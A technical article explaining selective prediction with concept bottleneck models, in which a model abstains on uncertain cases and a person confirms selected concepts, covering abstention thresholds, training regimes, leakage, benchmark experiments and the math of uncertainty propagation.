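# Selective prediction with human confirmation of uncertain concepts

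## What selective prediction with concept confirmation is

In selective prediction, a classifier labels an input when its confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise. The cases it abstains on usually go to a person. Concept confirmation extends this to models that predict the label from concepts, which are human-readable properties of the input, such as the presence of dots in a skin lesion. When such a model abstains, a person can check one or two of the uncertain concepts, and the model then recomputes the label using the person's answers.

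*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) illustrates the idea with the diagnosis of melanoma, a skin cancer. A model takes an image of a lesion and estimates the probability that each of several features is present, including dots, pigmentation and irregular vascular structures. It uses these estimates to calculate a 62% probability of melanoma. The required confidence is 90%, so the model abstains. A clinician then confirms that the image shows dots and irregular vascular structures, and the model can use these confirmed features to make the diagnosis itself.

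Such questions make sense to clinicians because they come from ordinary practice. Clinicians already use dots and streaks as cues in screening, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters*, a paper on benchmarks for this type of model.

### Abstention, coverage and selective accuracy

Take a task with two possible labels, where y = 1 means melanoma and y = 0 means no melanoma. For each case the model computes a label probability, its estimate of the chance that y = 1. A threshold τ, between 0 and 0.5, turns that probability into an output:

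- below τ, the model gives the label 0
- above 1−τ, it gives the label 1
- from τ to 1−τ, it abstains, which the literature writes as ⊥.

The interval from τ to 1−τ is the abstention band. In the melanoma example, τ is 0.1, so the band runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the 62% probability falls well inside it. The rule treats the two labels alike, so a lesion with a 5% probability of melanoma gets the label "no melanoma" because the model is 95% confident of that label.

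A smaller τ widens the band, so the model answers less often. At τ = 0 the band covers every probability and the model never answers, while at τ = 0.5 the band shrinks to a single point and the model almost always answers. This follows from the formula in Joren and colleagues' paper, although a figure caption there reverses the two extremes.

Two quantities describe how such a model performs. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a label. Selective accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct. Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 lesion images through a model, which labels 600 of them and gets 570 right. Its coverage is 60%, and its selective accuracy is 95% because the 400 unlabeled images are not counted.

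Neither number means much without the other. A model that labelled a single easy image and abstained on the other 999 could have a selective accuracy of 100% and would be useless. Joren and colleagues therefore state the aim as a constrained problem. Writing ŷ for the model's output and α for the target accuracy, the task is to

maximise Pr(ŷ ≠ ⊥) subject to Pr(ŷ = y | ŷ ≠ ⊥) ≥ α.

The model should label as many cases as possible, provided that at least a share α of the labels it gives are correct. The accuracy requirement α is fixed in advance, and coverage depends on how many cases the model can label while meeting it.

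The target α concerns an average over many cases, while the threshold τ applies to each case separately. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, connects them. If the label probabilities are calibrated, every label outside the band has at least a 1−τ chance of being right, so the average accuracy of these labels is also at least 1−τ.

### A model in two parts

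Any classifier that produces a probability can abstain in this way, with or without concepts. Confirmation needs a concept bottleneck model, in which the input influences the label only through the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the model after this structure in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

Here, each of m concepts is either present (1) or absent (0). The first part of the model is a set of concept detectors. For a given image, the detector for concept k returns q_k, the probability that the concept is present. The second part is the front-end model, f, which takes a list of concept values, not the image, and returns a label probability. For melanoma, f encodes how strongly concepts such as dots and irregular vessels count for or against the diagnosis. Because the detectors produce probabilities but f takes zeros and ones, the model connects the two parts through uncertainty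 propagation, which averages the output of f over the possible concept values.

A person's answer has a definite effect in a bottleneck model because the image can influence the label only through the concepts. Koh and colleagues compare this design with two similar ones. The first trains a network to predict the concepts and the label side by side from the same image. Correcting a concept in that network does not change the label, because the label does not depend on the concept prediction. The second gives the front-end model both the concepts and the raw image. A correction then has some effect, but the model may still get evidence about the same concept from the image, so nobody can change that concept in isolation.

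One drawback is that f cannot use relevant information in the image that the concepts leave out. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that when the concepts are incomplete, this approach may perform much worse than an ordinary end-to-end model, and an ordinary selective classifier may be the better choice.

The design also applies beyond images. Skirzyński and colleagues point out the same structure in what they call typed decision models, in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions (the concepts) about an input and a rule (the front-end model) maps the answers to a decision.

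### What confirmation does

Confirmation means that a person settles the value of a concept and that this value replaces the detector's probability. Let S be the set of concepts that the person settles on one case, and let c_k be the true value of concept k. The front-end model then works from a new list of values p_k, where

p_k = c_k if k is in S, and p_k = q_k otherwise.

If a detector gives dots a probability of 0.55 and the clinician sees dots, the 0.55 becomes 1. If the clinician sees none, it becomes 0. The other concepts keep their probabilities. Unlike in everyday use, "confirm" here covers both answers, and a "no" can be just as useful as a "yes".

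The model then recomputes the label probability and applies the same band as before. If the new probability is above 1−τ or below τ, the model gives a label. Otherwise, it continues to abstain. An answer that contradicts the evidence from the other concepts can move the probability towards the middle.

The definition uses the true value c_k, so it assumes that the person answers correctly. Joren and colleagues restrict their method to "human-verifiable" concepts, which the people answering can detect correctly. This is a substantial assumption, because deciding whether a lesion has irregular vascular structures takes more judgement than identifying the colour of a bird's wing usually does.

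Terminology varies between papers. Koh and colleagues use the term "test-time intervention" for replacing a predicted concept with its true value, which a person supplies. Joren and colleagues prefer "confirmation", to distinguish their procedure from other ways a person might change a detector's output. Skirzyński and colleagues use "intervention" as the general term, with confirmation and manipulation as its two kinds. Manipulation means editing the input itself, for instance by enhancing the dots in an image until the detector registers them.

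Whatever it is called, confirmation changes a value inside the model without changing the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Removing the swelling would not cure the arthritis, but confirming whether the joint is swollen can still improve the model's prediction. Concepts therefore need to be informative about the label but don't have to cause it.

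### Three ways to use a person's time

A clinic with a melanoma model and a limited number of clinicians could divide the work in several ways.

It could have a clinician decide every case, with the model as an adviser. Skirzyński and colleagues call this decision support. The clinician can check the model's concept predictions before deciding. Every case gets human attention, but the clinician has just as many cases to handle.

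Alternatively, the model could label the cases it is confident about, and a clinician could judge in full each case on which it abstains. This is ordinary selective classification, and Joren and colleagues describe the result as partial automation. In the example of 1,000 images, 600 need no clinician and 400 need a complete diagnosis. The model's work on those 400 is largely wasted, since the clinician starts again from the image.

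With concept confirmation, the clinician begins on the same 400 images by answering selected questions. Suppose the clinician checks two concepts per image, 800 checks in all, and the model can then label 250 of the images. Coverage rises from 60% to 85%, and 150 images remain for full diagnosis. Because 800 checks have replaced 250 diagnoses, this saves time only if a check takes less than about 31% as long as a diagnosis. The extra coverage counts only if the labels given after confirmation also meet the accuracy target.

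The case for confirmation thus rests on concepts being easier to judge than labels. Koh and colleagues suggest that this holds for birds, where a person may readily see the colour of a wing without knowing the species. Joren and colleagues add that judging concepts may take less expertise as well as less time. A non-expert might confirm that a wing is red, while naming the species might take a specialist. In other tasks, confirmation saves effort because the person has fewer things to check. Skirzyński and colleagues use the example of validating completed Sudoku boards, which must satisfy 27 rules, one for each row, column and block. In their illustration, the model abstains and asks a person to verify only one block and one row.

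The argument fails for some tasks. If a clinician has to study the whole lesion before saying whether its vessels are irregular, they may need little extra effort to diagnose it, in which case confirming concepts would save little effort.

In both selective classification and concept confirmation, nobody reviews the cases on which the model was confident from the start. If a detector wrongly reports a concept with high confidence, the result can be a wrong label outside the band, and the clinician receives no question about it. Choosing α therefore means deciding how many unreviewed errors are tolerable. With α at 90%, up to one in ten of the model's labels may be wrong and the system still meets its specification.

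### Where the two ideas come from

Abstention is the much older idea. Chow (1957) treated automatic character recognition as a statistical decision problem and gave separate weights to errors, rejections (where the machine declines to name the character) and correct recognitions. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

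The abstention band follows from this approach. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) set out the 1970 model in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. A wrong label incurs a loss of 1, a correct label incurs none, and an abstention incurs a fixed loss ε. If the probability of melanoma is p, the expected loss is 1−p for the label "melanoma" and p for "no melanoma". Abstaining has the lowest expected loss when both exceed ε, that is, when p lies between ε and 1−ε. This is the band above, with τ = ε.

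Someone has to measure the harm of an abstention in the same units as the harm of an error, which Franc and colleagues observe is hard when the two harms are different in kind. Setting a limit on errors avoids this problem. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the name "selective classification" for the field and studied the trade-off between coverage and error. In one of its examples, a system takes an error limit of 2% and returns a classifier with the largest possible coverage within that limit. This is Joren and colleagues' constrained problem with α set to 98%. Franc and colleagues call it the bounded-improvement model. Joren and colleagues cite them for it but call it "bounded abstention", a name Franc and colleagues reserve for the reverse problem of minimising error at a guaranteed coverage.

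Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule when the true probabilities are known: answer when the risk of error on the case is below a cut-off, and abstain when it is above. A model trained on limited data has only estimates of those probabilities, so a cut-off is not always the best rule. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that when a perfect classifier exists and no error is acceptable, the best strategy is to abstain on every input on which the classifiers consistent with the training data disagree.

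Predicting through concepts has a shorter history. Koh and colleagues present their work as a return to an existing idea, citing systems from 2009 that recognised faces and identified animals. End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than those systems. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn a modern network into a bottleneck model, mainly so that a person could correct its concepts. However, their model answers every case and doesn't indicate which ones a person should check.

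Joren and colleagues combined selective prediction with concept confirmation in 2024. They argue that intervention is impractical for routine automation if an expert has to check each prediction, and abstention limits confirmation to the uncertain cases. Skirzyński and colleagues have since made the combination one of the two use cases in their benchmarks. Berk Ustun is an author of both papers, so the later one continues the same research programme and is not an outside assessment.

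### The order of the steps

Building and running such a system involves a sequence of choices, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. The developers choose the concepts and train the detectors and the front-end model.
2. For each case, the system combines the detectors' probabilities into one label probability.
3. The developers set τ so that the labels outside the band meet the accuracy target α.
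4. On the abstained cases, a selection rule ranks the concepts by how much an answer is likely to help, and picks some for confirmation within a budget. Joren and colleagues use a greedy rule, which takes the most promising remaining concept each time.
5. A person answers, and the system recomputes the label probability and applies the band again. If people make mistakes on these concepts, the system needs some way to allow for that.
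6. The developers measure coverage, selective accuracy and human effort, and check that the accuracy target still holds for the cases that the model labelled only after confirmation.

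## Choosing the concepts and training the two models

Developers first choose a list of concepts. A person must be able to verify each concept, each must be relevant to the label, and the list must include everything important.

It is often unclear whether a person can verify a concept's value. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept-based models since 2020 and marked eight as having subjective concepts, including both melanoma datasets, Derm7pt and PH2. If two dermatologists can disagree about the same lesion's pigment pattern, the "true value" of that concept depends partly on who annotated the dataset.

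A concept is relevant to the label if changing its value changes the probability that the front-end model f returns. For example, a clinician can easily see whether a lesion is on the left or right arm, but the answer would not change the probability of melanoma.

Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. Joren and colleagues write it as an assumption about probabilities:

p(y | c, x) = p(y | c),

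where x is the image and c is the list of true concept values. Someone who knew every concept value would learn nothing more about the diagnosis from the image itself. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that this typically fails in real tasks. Longer lists would help, but a list of m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m. When the list is incomplete, the way the developers train the model determines whether confirmation still works.

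### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues' original work on these models gave developers three ways to train the detectors and the front-end model:

- Independent training fits the detectors on images and their concept labels. It fits f separately, on the true concept values and the labels.
- Sequential training fits the detectors first, then fits f on the detectors' outputs.
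- Joint training fits both parts together, with one objective that counts errors on the concepts and errors on the label.

Joren and colleagues require independent training because confirmation depends on it. Their front-end model, f, learns only from true concept values, which are 0 or 1. When a clinician confirms that dots are present, f receives a 1 that means the same thing as every 1 in its training data.

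Sequential training breaks this match. Suppose a detector mistakes hairs for dots, and hairs are more common in the images of benign lesions. A front-end model that learns from this detector's outputs will treat "dots present" as evidence against melanoma. This works well enough on the training data, because the detector makes the same mistake throughout. But when a clinician correctly confirms that dots are present, the model lowers the probability of melanoma, even though real dots are evidence for it.

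Even with independent training, a clinician's correct answer can make a prediction worse. One detector might miss irregular vessels while another reports streaks that aren't there, and the two mistakes might roughly cancel. If the clinician corrects only the streaks, the predicted probability of melanoma falls, and the model may miss a melanoma it had labelled correctly. These errors happen on individual cases, whereas a sequentially trained model can go wrong systematically.

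The independent approach also works with standard tools. Joren and colleagues suggest a standard deep learning method for the detectors and, for f, logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. If some images lack some concept labels, developers can train a separate detector for each concept and so use every label they have. Starting from an existing image model reduces the computation. If the rule from concepts to label is already known, as it is for a Sudoku board, developers can write f down instead of training it.

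### Leakage

Leakage is information about the label that a detector's output carries beyond the concept's true value. Almudévar and colleagues trace it to the training objective, which rewards a detector for retaining all the information about its concept but doesn't penalise it for retaining other information. In the worst case, the internal score for "dots" could encode the entire image and still predict dots perfectly.

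Joint training can make a correct confirmation harmful. For example, a jointly trained melanoma model might have no concept for lesion size and pass the detectors' probabilities straight to the front-end model f. Size helps to predict the label, so the dots detector learns to encode it, returning 0.80 for small lesions with dots and 0.95 for large ones, and f learns to treat 0.95 as much more suspicious than 0.80. When a clinician correctly confirms the dots on a small benign lesion, the 0.80 becomes 1, which f treats as the sign of a very large lesion, and the model may switch from a right label to a wrong one.

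Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report figures that fit this account. They compared joint and independent training on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. With soft outputs (graded values), label accuracy was 70.8% for joint training and 63.9% for independent training. With hard outputs (only 0 or 1), it was 65.0% and 64.4%. Leakage through the graded values is a plausible explanation for joint training's seven-point advantage with soft outputs, since nearly all of it disappeared with hard outputs. Better concept detection does not explain the advantage, because all four models detected concepts with the same accuracy, 95.6%.

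The pattern was weaker on other datasets. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, joint training led by about two points with either kind of output. On aPY, a third image dataset, it led by half a point with soft outputs, which is less than the variation between runs. Rounding doesn't eliminate leakage. Galliamov and colleagues cite earlier work that found it with both kinds of output. Margeloiu and colleagues, whom they also cite, found in 2021 that independent training came closest to what a bottleneck model should do, while joint and sequential training tended to encode extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues also found that under all three regimes, the detectors often relied on parts of the image with no meaningful connection to the concept.

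Another problem arises when f takes a raw score with no upper limit, because a probability of exactly 1 then corresponds to an infinite score. Koh and colleagues worked around this by replacing the score with the 95th percentile of its values in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". Almudévar and colleagues object that if the score encodes more than the concept, the concept's value can't determine what the score should be.

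Both recent papers try to remove leakage by adding a penalty during training. Almudévar and colleagues pull the score for each concept towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A score that stays close to one of these two values can carry little other information, and when a person confirms whether a concept is present, it is clear which value to use.

Galliamov and colleagues instead penalise the mutual information between the image and the concept outputs, which measures how much can be inferred about one from the other. On CUB, this raised the accuracy of the independently trained model with hard outputs from 64.4% to as much as 69.1%. On AwA2, the same kind of model lost 0.2 to 1.3 points, depending on the version of the penalty, although they describe the improvement as consistent across models and datasets.

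Independent training is the simpler precaution for a system that relies on human confirmation. The detectors' outputs may still carry extra information, but f has not been trained to use it.

### The robots experiment

On real data, nobody knows the complete list of relevant concepts, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the model or the list. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a task in which a model classifies small images of fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". The researchers wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, but the model receives only images and concept labels.

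The rule computes a score from the robot's body parts. A closed mouth, a round head, a round body, antennae and triangular ears add 6 points each, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 points, elbows subtract 2, and a constant of 16.5 comes off the total so that the two types are equally common. The label is then random, with

Pr(Glorp) = σ(4.2 × score),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For 92% of robots the rule gives one type a probability above 99%. A model that knew every body part would be right 99% of the time.

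The researchers trained on 3,800 images, tested on 10,000 and repeated everything with ten random seeds. Their black-box baseline, a neural network that predicts a robot's type directly from the image, was 88% accurate.

The experiment differs from selective classification in that the model labels every robot, so the figures are accuracies without coverage. A robot receives corrections only if the answers have more than a 20% chance of changing its label. The results below assume that every answer is correct; mistaken answers reduce the gains considerably.

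With the true concepts, meaning those in the rule, the bottleneck model started at 84.5%, below the baseline. It rose to 91.8% when a person could correct one concept per robot and to 92.0% when the person could correct all seven. Nearly all of the gain came from the first correction, mainly because the knees are too small to make out in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The knee detector did no better than chance, so a person's answer about the knees gave the model information it could not get from the image.

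The corrected model reached 92% accuracy, rather than the 99% that full knowledge would give, because the seven "true" concepts leave out elbows, which affect the label but can't be confirmed. If every robot is equally common, elbows decide the likelier type for about 16% of robots, and a model without them can do little better than guess on those. The best possible accuracy with the seven concepts is therefore about 93%.

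#### A missing concept

The second version of the task imitates real annotators, who list the concepts they can see in a sample. Robot feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, and the rule depends only on whether they are pointy. The training images contained six of the ten shapes, so the list of "discovered" concepts had a separate entry for each of those six and no entry for pointy feet in general.

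With this list, accuracy rose from 77.6% without corrections to 83.5% with one and 85.7% with all of them, about two points below the baseline. Most of the loss came from the 40% of test robots whose feet had one of the four unfamiliar shapes. A person can correctly answer "no" to all six foot questions about such a robot, and the model still has no information on whether the feet are pointy. After full correction, the model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. With the true concepts, the figures were 91% and 93%.

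A larger budget or better experts would not close this gap. A threshold would also offer limited protection, because no robot in f's training data lacks all six foot shapes. For such a robot, f would be extrapolating and could assign a high probability to the wrong label.

#### A concept that the front-end model ignores

Developers sometimes use domain knowledge to restrict the sign of a concept's weight. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with the knees concept by requiring its weight in f to be zero or positive, so that it could not count against a robot being a Glorp. The true effect is negative, so training set the weight to zero. The mistake was easy to overlook because accuracy on the training data fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. Before corrections, the restricted model did better on the test robots than the unrestricted one because it no longer used the knee detector, which was no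 better than chance.

The restricted model had also stopped using the answer that mattered most. Correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points to its score but about 8 to the other model's, which put the other model ahead. A developer who compared the two without corrections would have picked the restricted model, which is worse when people correct the concepts.

### Machine-made concepts

Annotation is expensive, so many developers let other models choose or label the concepts. The label-free concept bottleneck model, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, labels concepts with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Skirzyński and colleagues trained this kind of model on three machine-made concept sets for the robots. The first set kept the discovered concepts but took their labels from CLIP, the second used concepts written by the large language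 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third used single words ranked by CLIP.

On all three sets, the person's correct answers made the model less accurate. When the person could correct every concept, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% with CLIP's labels, from 72.7% to 64.1% with the language model's concepts and from 74.2% to 68.4% with the single words. The 53.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the robots are Glorps.

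To find the cause, the researchers rounded each model's own concept probabilities to 0 or 1 and supplied them as if a person had given them. This changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse, so any loss had to come from replacing the detector's output. On the robots that received corrections, the label-free model with CLIP's labels lost 11.3 points this way, compared with 14.7 points when the answers were true. With the other two sets of labels, the losses were 7.8 and 5.2 points for both kinds of answer.

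The standard model with true or discovered concepts did no worse when its own concept answers were rounded to 0 or 1, because its front-end model had learned from 0s and 1s. Using the true answers instead improved its result on the same measure by more than 25 points.

Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models with machine-made concepts rely on leakage. The test shows that replacement itself causes most of the damage, but it shows less clearly why, because the label-free model uses the percentile workaround. Moving a moderate score to the 5th or 95th percentile removes its extra information but also makes it extreme, and either effect could change the label.

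#### Checks on real images

The researchers repeated the comparison on two real datasets. One of them, Derm7pt, contains images of skin lesions that clinicians annotated with seven concepts. A model trained on the clinicians' concepts rose from 69.0% to 72.5% with one correction, 73.6% with two and 83.8% with five, and correcting the last two concepts added nothing. The label-free model started at 69.7%, dropped to about 60% with two or five corrections, and returned to 68.8% when a person could correct all the concepts. These figures are averages over five runs for the first model and three for the second.

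This is the more relevant check for melanoma, and it clearly favours human annotation. The gain may require several answers per lesion, since two corrections produced less than a third of it.

The CUB check used 25 bird species, about 1,400 images, 312 attributes and a single run. When a person corrected every attribute, the accuracy of the model with human-annotated attributes rose from 39.6% to 70.6%, while that of the label-free model fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. But confirming 312 attributes to identify one bird is impractical, and with up to ten corrections the first model reached only 42.5%, while the label-free model was still at 83.3%. Even fully corrected, the first model was less accurate than the label-free model with no corrections. Noise in CUB's raw attribute labels held the first model back. For this task, an ordinary selective classifier might well be the better choice.

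### Other kinds of bottleneck model

Several later designs use more information from the image to predict the label. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three of them on the robots. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single value. A probabilistic concept bottleneck model treats each concept as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. An energy-based concept bottleneck model trains concept detection and label prediction together, using a function that scores how well concepts and labels fit. The table gives their accuracy with a limit of zero, one or all human-confirmed concepts per robot, when all the human answers are correct.

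| Model | True concepts: none | one | all | Discovered concepts: none | one | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% | 87.2% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |

With the true concepts, the energy-based model had the highest accuracy before any correction and the lowest after one correction. With the discovered concepts, no design beat the 88% baseline, even though all three newer designs could in principle have recovered the missing foot shape from the image. The differences come mostly from what each model substitutes for a concept when a person answers.

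The concept embedding model has two embeddings for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". During training, it randomly replaces some of its own concept predictions with true values, so errors on the label help shape both embeddings. The label predictor can therefore use a correction even for knees, which the detector can't see. The model had a different problem with the discovered concepts. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat with 99% accuracy, so the embeddings contained the information. A classifier trained on familiar feet was 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The label predictor had also learned only from familiar feet, and it made little use of the information.

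In the probabilistic model, the substitutes for "present" and "absent" learn to match the concept detector and have no direct link to the label. Where the detector does little better than chance, the two substitutes are almost identical. An answer about knees then replaces whatever the image had contributed with a value that carries almost no information.

A variant of the task in which 87.5% of robots are Glorps showed this. The label depended on three concepts, and the detector did no better than chance on two of them. The probabilistic model labeled every robot a Glorp, and its accuracy stayed at 87.5% even after a person correctly confirmed one concept per robot. The same help raised the standard model's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. In medicine, where the disease is usually the rare class, a model like the probabilistic one could look accurate while giving clinicians no reliable way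 to correct the diagnoses it misses.

The energy-based model predicts the label from the image until a person answers a question, and from the concepts afterwards. The initial drop occurs because, after the first answer, the label depends on concept predictions that are mostly uncorrected. Learning the incomplete list of discovered concepts had also damaged the model's representation of the image, as shown by an 8-point gain in accuracy when the model was retrained without its concept objectives.

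Published leakage scores would not have revealed all of this. One of them measures how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does. In a single run with the discovered concepts, the score was 0.108 for the probabilistic model, 0.098 for the concept embedding model, 0.052 for the standard model and 0.002 for the energy-based model. A lower score is better, but the energy-based model's is low because that model initially takes its label from the image and doesn't need to pass extra information through the concepts. Developers who plan to use confirmation are better off measuring accuracy with corrections than relying on such a score.

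### Language models as detectors

Skirzyński and colleagues describe typed decision models in which a language model replaces trained detectors. The language model returns a probability for each possible answer to a question, so for a yes-or-no question, q_k is the probability of "yes".

One use is deciding whether a software agent may take its next action. A developer might ask whether the action deletes data, whether the user requested it, and whether someone can reverse it. If only the second answer is uncertain, a person could answer that question without examining the whole action.

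This removes the need to collect thousands of labelled examples for each concept before building a detector. A person must still be able to answer the questions, and a question that the developer forgot to ask is still a missing concept, like the robots' pointy feet. If the developer writes f as a rule in terms of true answers, it behaves like an independently trained front-end model. Fitting f to the language model's probabilities would be sequential training, and f might adapt to the language model's recurring mistakes.

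Developers also should not assume that the probabilities are reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from 2025, answered about 80% of the concept questions about the robots correctly overall, but only half of those about knees. Developers therefore need a sample with known answers that is large enough to check each question separately.

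## Computing a label probability from uncertain concepts

The simplest way to pass the detectors' probabilities to the front-end model f is to round them, so that a concept with a probability above 0.5 counts as present and any other as absent. Rounding treats a probability of 0.6 the same as one of 0.99, so f can give a label a very high probability even when the concept probabilities are close to 0.5.

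The following example, case A, uses three concepts and the front-end model from Joren and colleagues' synthetic data:

f(c) = σ(1·c₁ + 2·c₂ + 3·c₃ − 2).

Suppose the detectors return q = (0.6, 0.7, 0.6). Rounding turns this into (1, 1, 1), which gives a score of 4 and a label probability of 0.982, so the model answers at τ = 0.1. But if the concepts are independent, the chance that all three are present is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25%, so f receives at least one wrong input in about 75% of such cases.

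### The propagation formula

Uncertainty propagation avoids this by averaging the output of f instead of rounding its inputs. Joren and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the completeness condition, p(y | c, x) = p(y | c), holds and that the concepts are independent given the image, meaning that learning one concept is present doesn't change the probability of any other.

The derivation starts from the law of total probability, with a sum over all lists c of m zeros and ones:

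p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c, x) · p(c | x).

The first assumption allows p(y | c) to replace p(y | c, x), and f estimates this quantity. The second splits p(c | x) into a product of separate probabilities, one per concept, which the detectors estimate. Together they give

f(q) = Σ_c f(c) · ∏_k q_k^(c_k) · (1 − q_k)^(1 − c_k).

Because of the exponents, each concept contributes a factor of q_k if it is present in the combination and 1 − q_k if it is absent. The sum has eight terms for case A.

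| c₁, c₂, c₃ | Weight | f(c) | Weight × f(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.048 | 0.119 | 0.006 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.072 | 0.269 | 0.019 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.056 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072 | 0.731 | 0.053 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.168 | 0.731 | 0.123 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108 | 0.881 | 0.095 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168 | 0.953 | 0.160 |
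| 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.252 | 0.982 | 0.247 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.759 |

The label probability is 0.759, well inside the band from 0.1 to 0.9, so the model abstains.

Putting the concept probabilities straight into the logistic function gives a score of 0.6 + 1.4 + 1.8 − 2 = 1.8 and a label probability of 0.858. This is closer to the right answer than 0.982 but still too high, because the logistic function is curved and its value at the average input differs from its average value. At τ = 0.15, this shortcut would produce a label, whereas propagation leads to abstention.

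Propagation can also make a model more confident. With q = (1, 0.4, 1), rounding sets the second concept to 0 and gives a label probability of 0.881, so the model abstains at τ = 0.1. Propagation averages this with 0.982, the label probability if the second concept is present, using weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The result is 0.921, so the model answers. The effect of propagation on coverage therefore varies between tasks, as Joren and colleagues' measurements on images confirm.

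The same formula works after a confirmation, with the updated values p_k in place of q_k. Every combination that contradicts the person's answer gets a weight of zero, so each answer halves the number of terms left in the sum.

### When the sum is too long

With m concepts, the sum has 2^m terms. The 17 binary concepts in Joren and colleagues' melanoma data give 131,072 terms, which a computer handles easily. The 112 concepts in their bird data give about 5 × 10³³. At a billion terms per second, computing the sum for one photograph would take more than 10¹⁷ years. Joren and colleagues say the amount of computation is negligible for most front-end models and suggest sampling when m is large.

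Sampling gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the label probability. For each of M draws, the system sets each concept k to 1 with probability q_k and to 0 otherwise, then runs f on the result. The estimate is the average of the M outputs. Its standard error is s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of f across draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

In case A, s is about 0.26, so the standard error is 0.08 with 10 draws, 0.026 with 100 and 0.0026 with 10,000. The formula doesn't depend on the number of concepts. Because f always lies between 0 and 1, s can't exceed 0.5, so the standard error with 10,000 draws is at most 0.005, whether there are 3 concepts or 112.

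The error matters most near the edge of the band. A hundred draws are plenty for case A, where the edge at 0.9 is more than five standard errors away. But a lesion with an exact probability of 0.89 could easily get a label on one run and an abstention on the next. More draws make this less likely. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate.

The structure of some front-end models makes sampling unnecessary. A Sudoku board is valid only if all 27 of its rules hold, so Skirzyński and colleagues write the label as the product of the 27 concepts. Every combination that includes a zero then contributes nothing, and the sum reduces to the product of the detectors' probabilities, q₁ × q₂ × … × q₂₇.

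Small doubts accumulate in this product. If each detector is 99% sure that its rule holds, the product is only 0.76, whereas rounding would give a probability of 1 that the board is valid. Skirzyński and colleagues make the same point about errors. If each detector independently errs at rate ε, the chance of mislabelling a valid board with m rules is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. At an error rate of 1%, that is 24% for an ordinary board and 38% for a 16-by-16 board with 48 rules.

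Logistic regression's output depends on the concepts only through one weighted sum. If the weights are whole numbers or are rounded to a fine grid, developers can compute the distribution of that sum by adding one concept at a time. Different combinations of concept values often have the same total, as two of the eight in case A do, so there can be far fewer than 2^m distinct totals.

### Where independence fails

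The second assumption is false for concepts that exclude each other. Bottleneck models usually need binary concepts, and Almudévar and colleagues describe the standard conversion, which turns a concept with k categories into k yes-or-no concepts. Joren and colleagues do this with the birds, splitting wing colour into concepts such as WingColorRed. CUB's 312 binary attributes come from 28 groups, so many are related.

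Suppose a blurred photograph shows a bird whose wings are either red or black, each with probability 0.5. The true distribution puts half the weight on "red only" and half on "black only". The independence assumption puts 0.25 on each of four combinations, including "both" and "neither", so half the weight goes to impossible combinations. An independently trained f was never trained on these combinations, so its outputs for them are extrapolations.

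Suppose f returns 0.95 for either colour alone and 0.05 for the two impossible combinations. The right label probability is 0.95, but the formula gives 0.5, and the model abstains. A person then confirms that the wings are red. Confirmation replaces only the value of that concept, so the probability of black and the label probability both stay at 0.5. The person then has to answer a second question, about black, even though its answer follows from the first.

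Dependence can also lead to a wrong label instead of an unnecessary abstention. Suppose a yellow breast and yellow underparts always occur together, each has a probability of 0.8, and either is enough for the label. The true label probability is 0.8, but the formula treats the two concepts as independent and gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. At τ = 0.1 the model therefore answers, and it is wrong for one in five such birds.

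When a detector's probability is close to 0 or 1, dependence between concepts can change the weights only slightly. Ignoring it therefore causes errors mainly on images with several uncertain concepts, where abstention and confirmation matter most.

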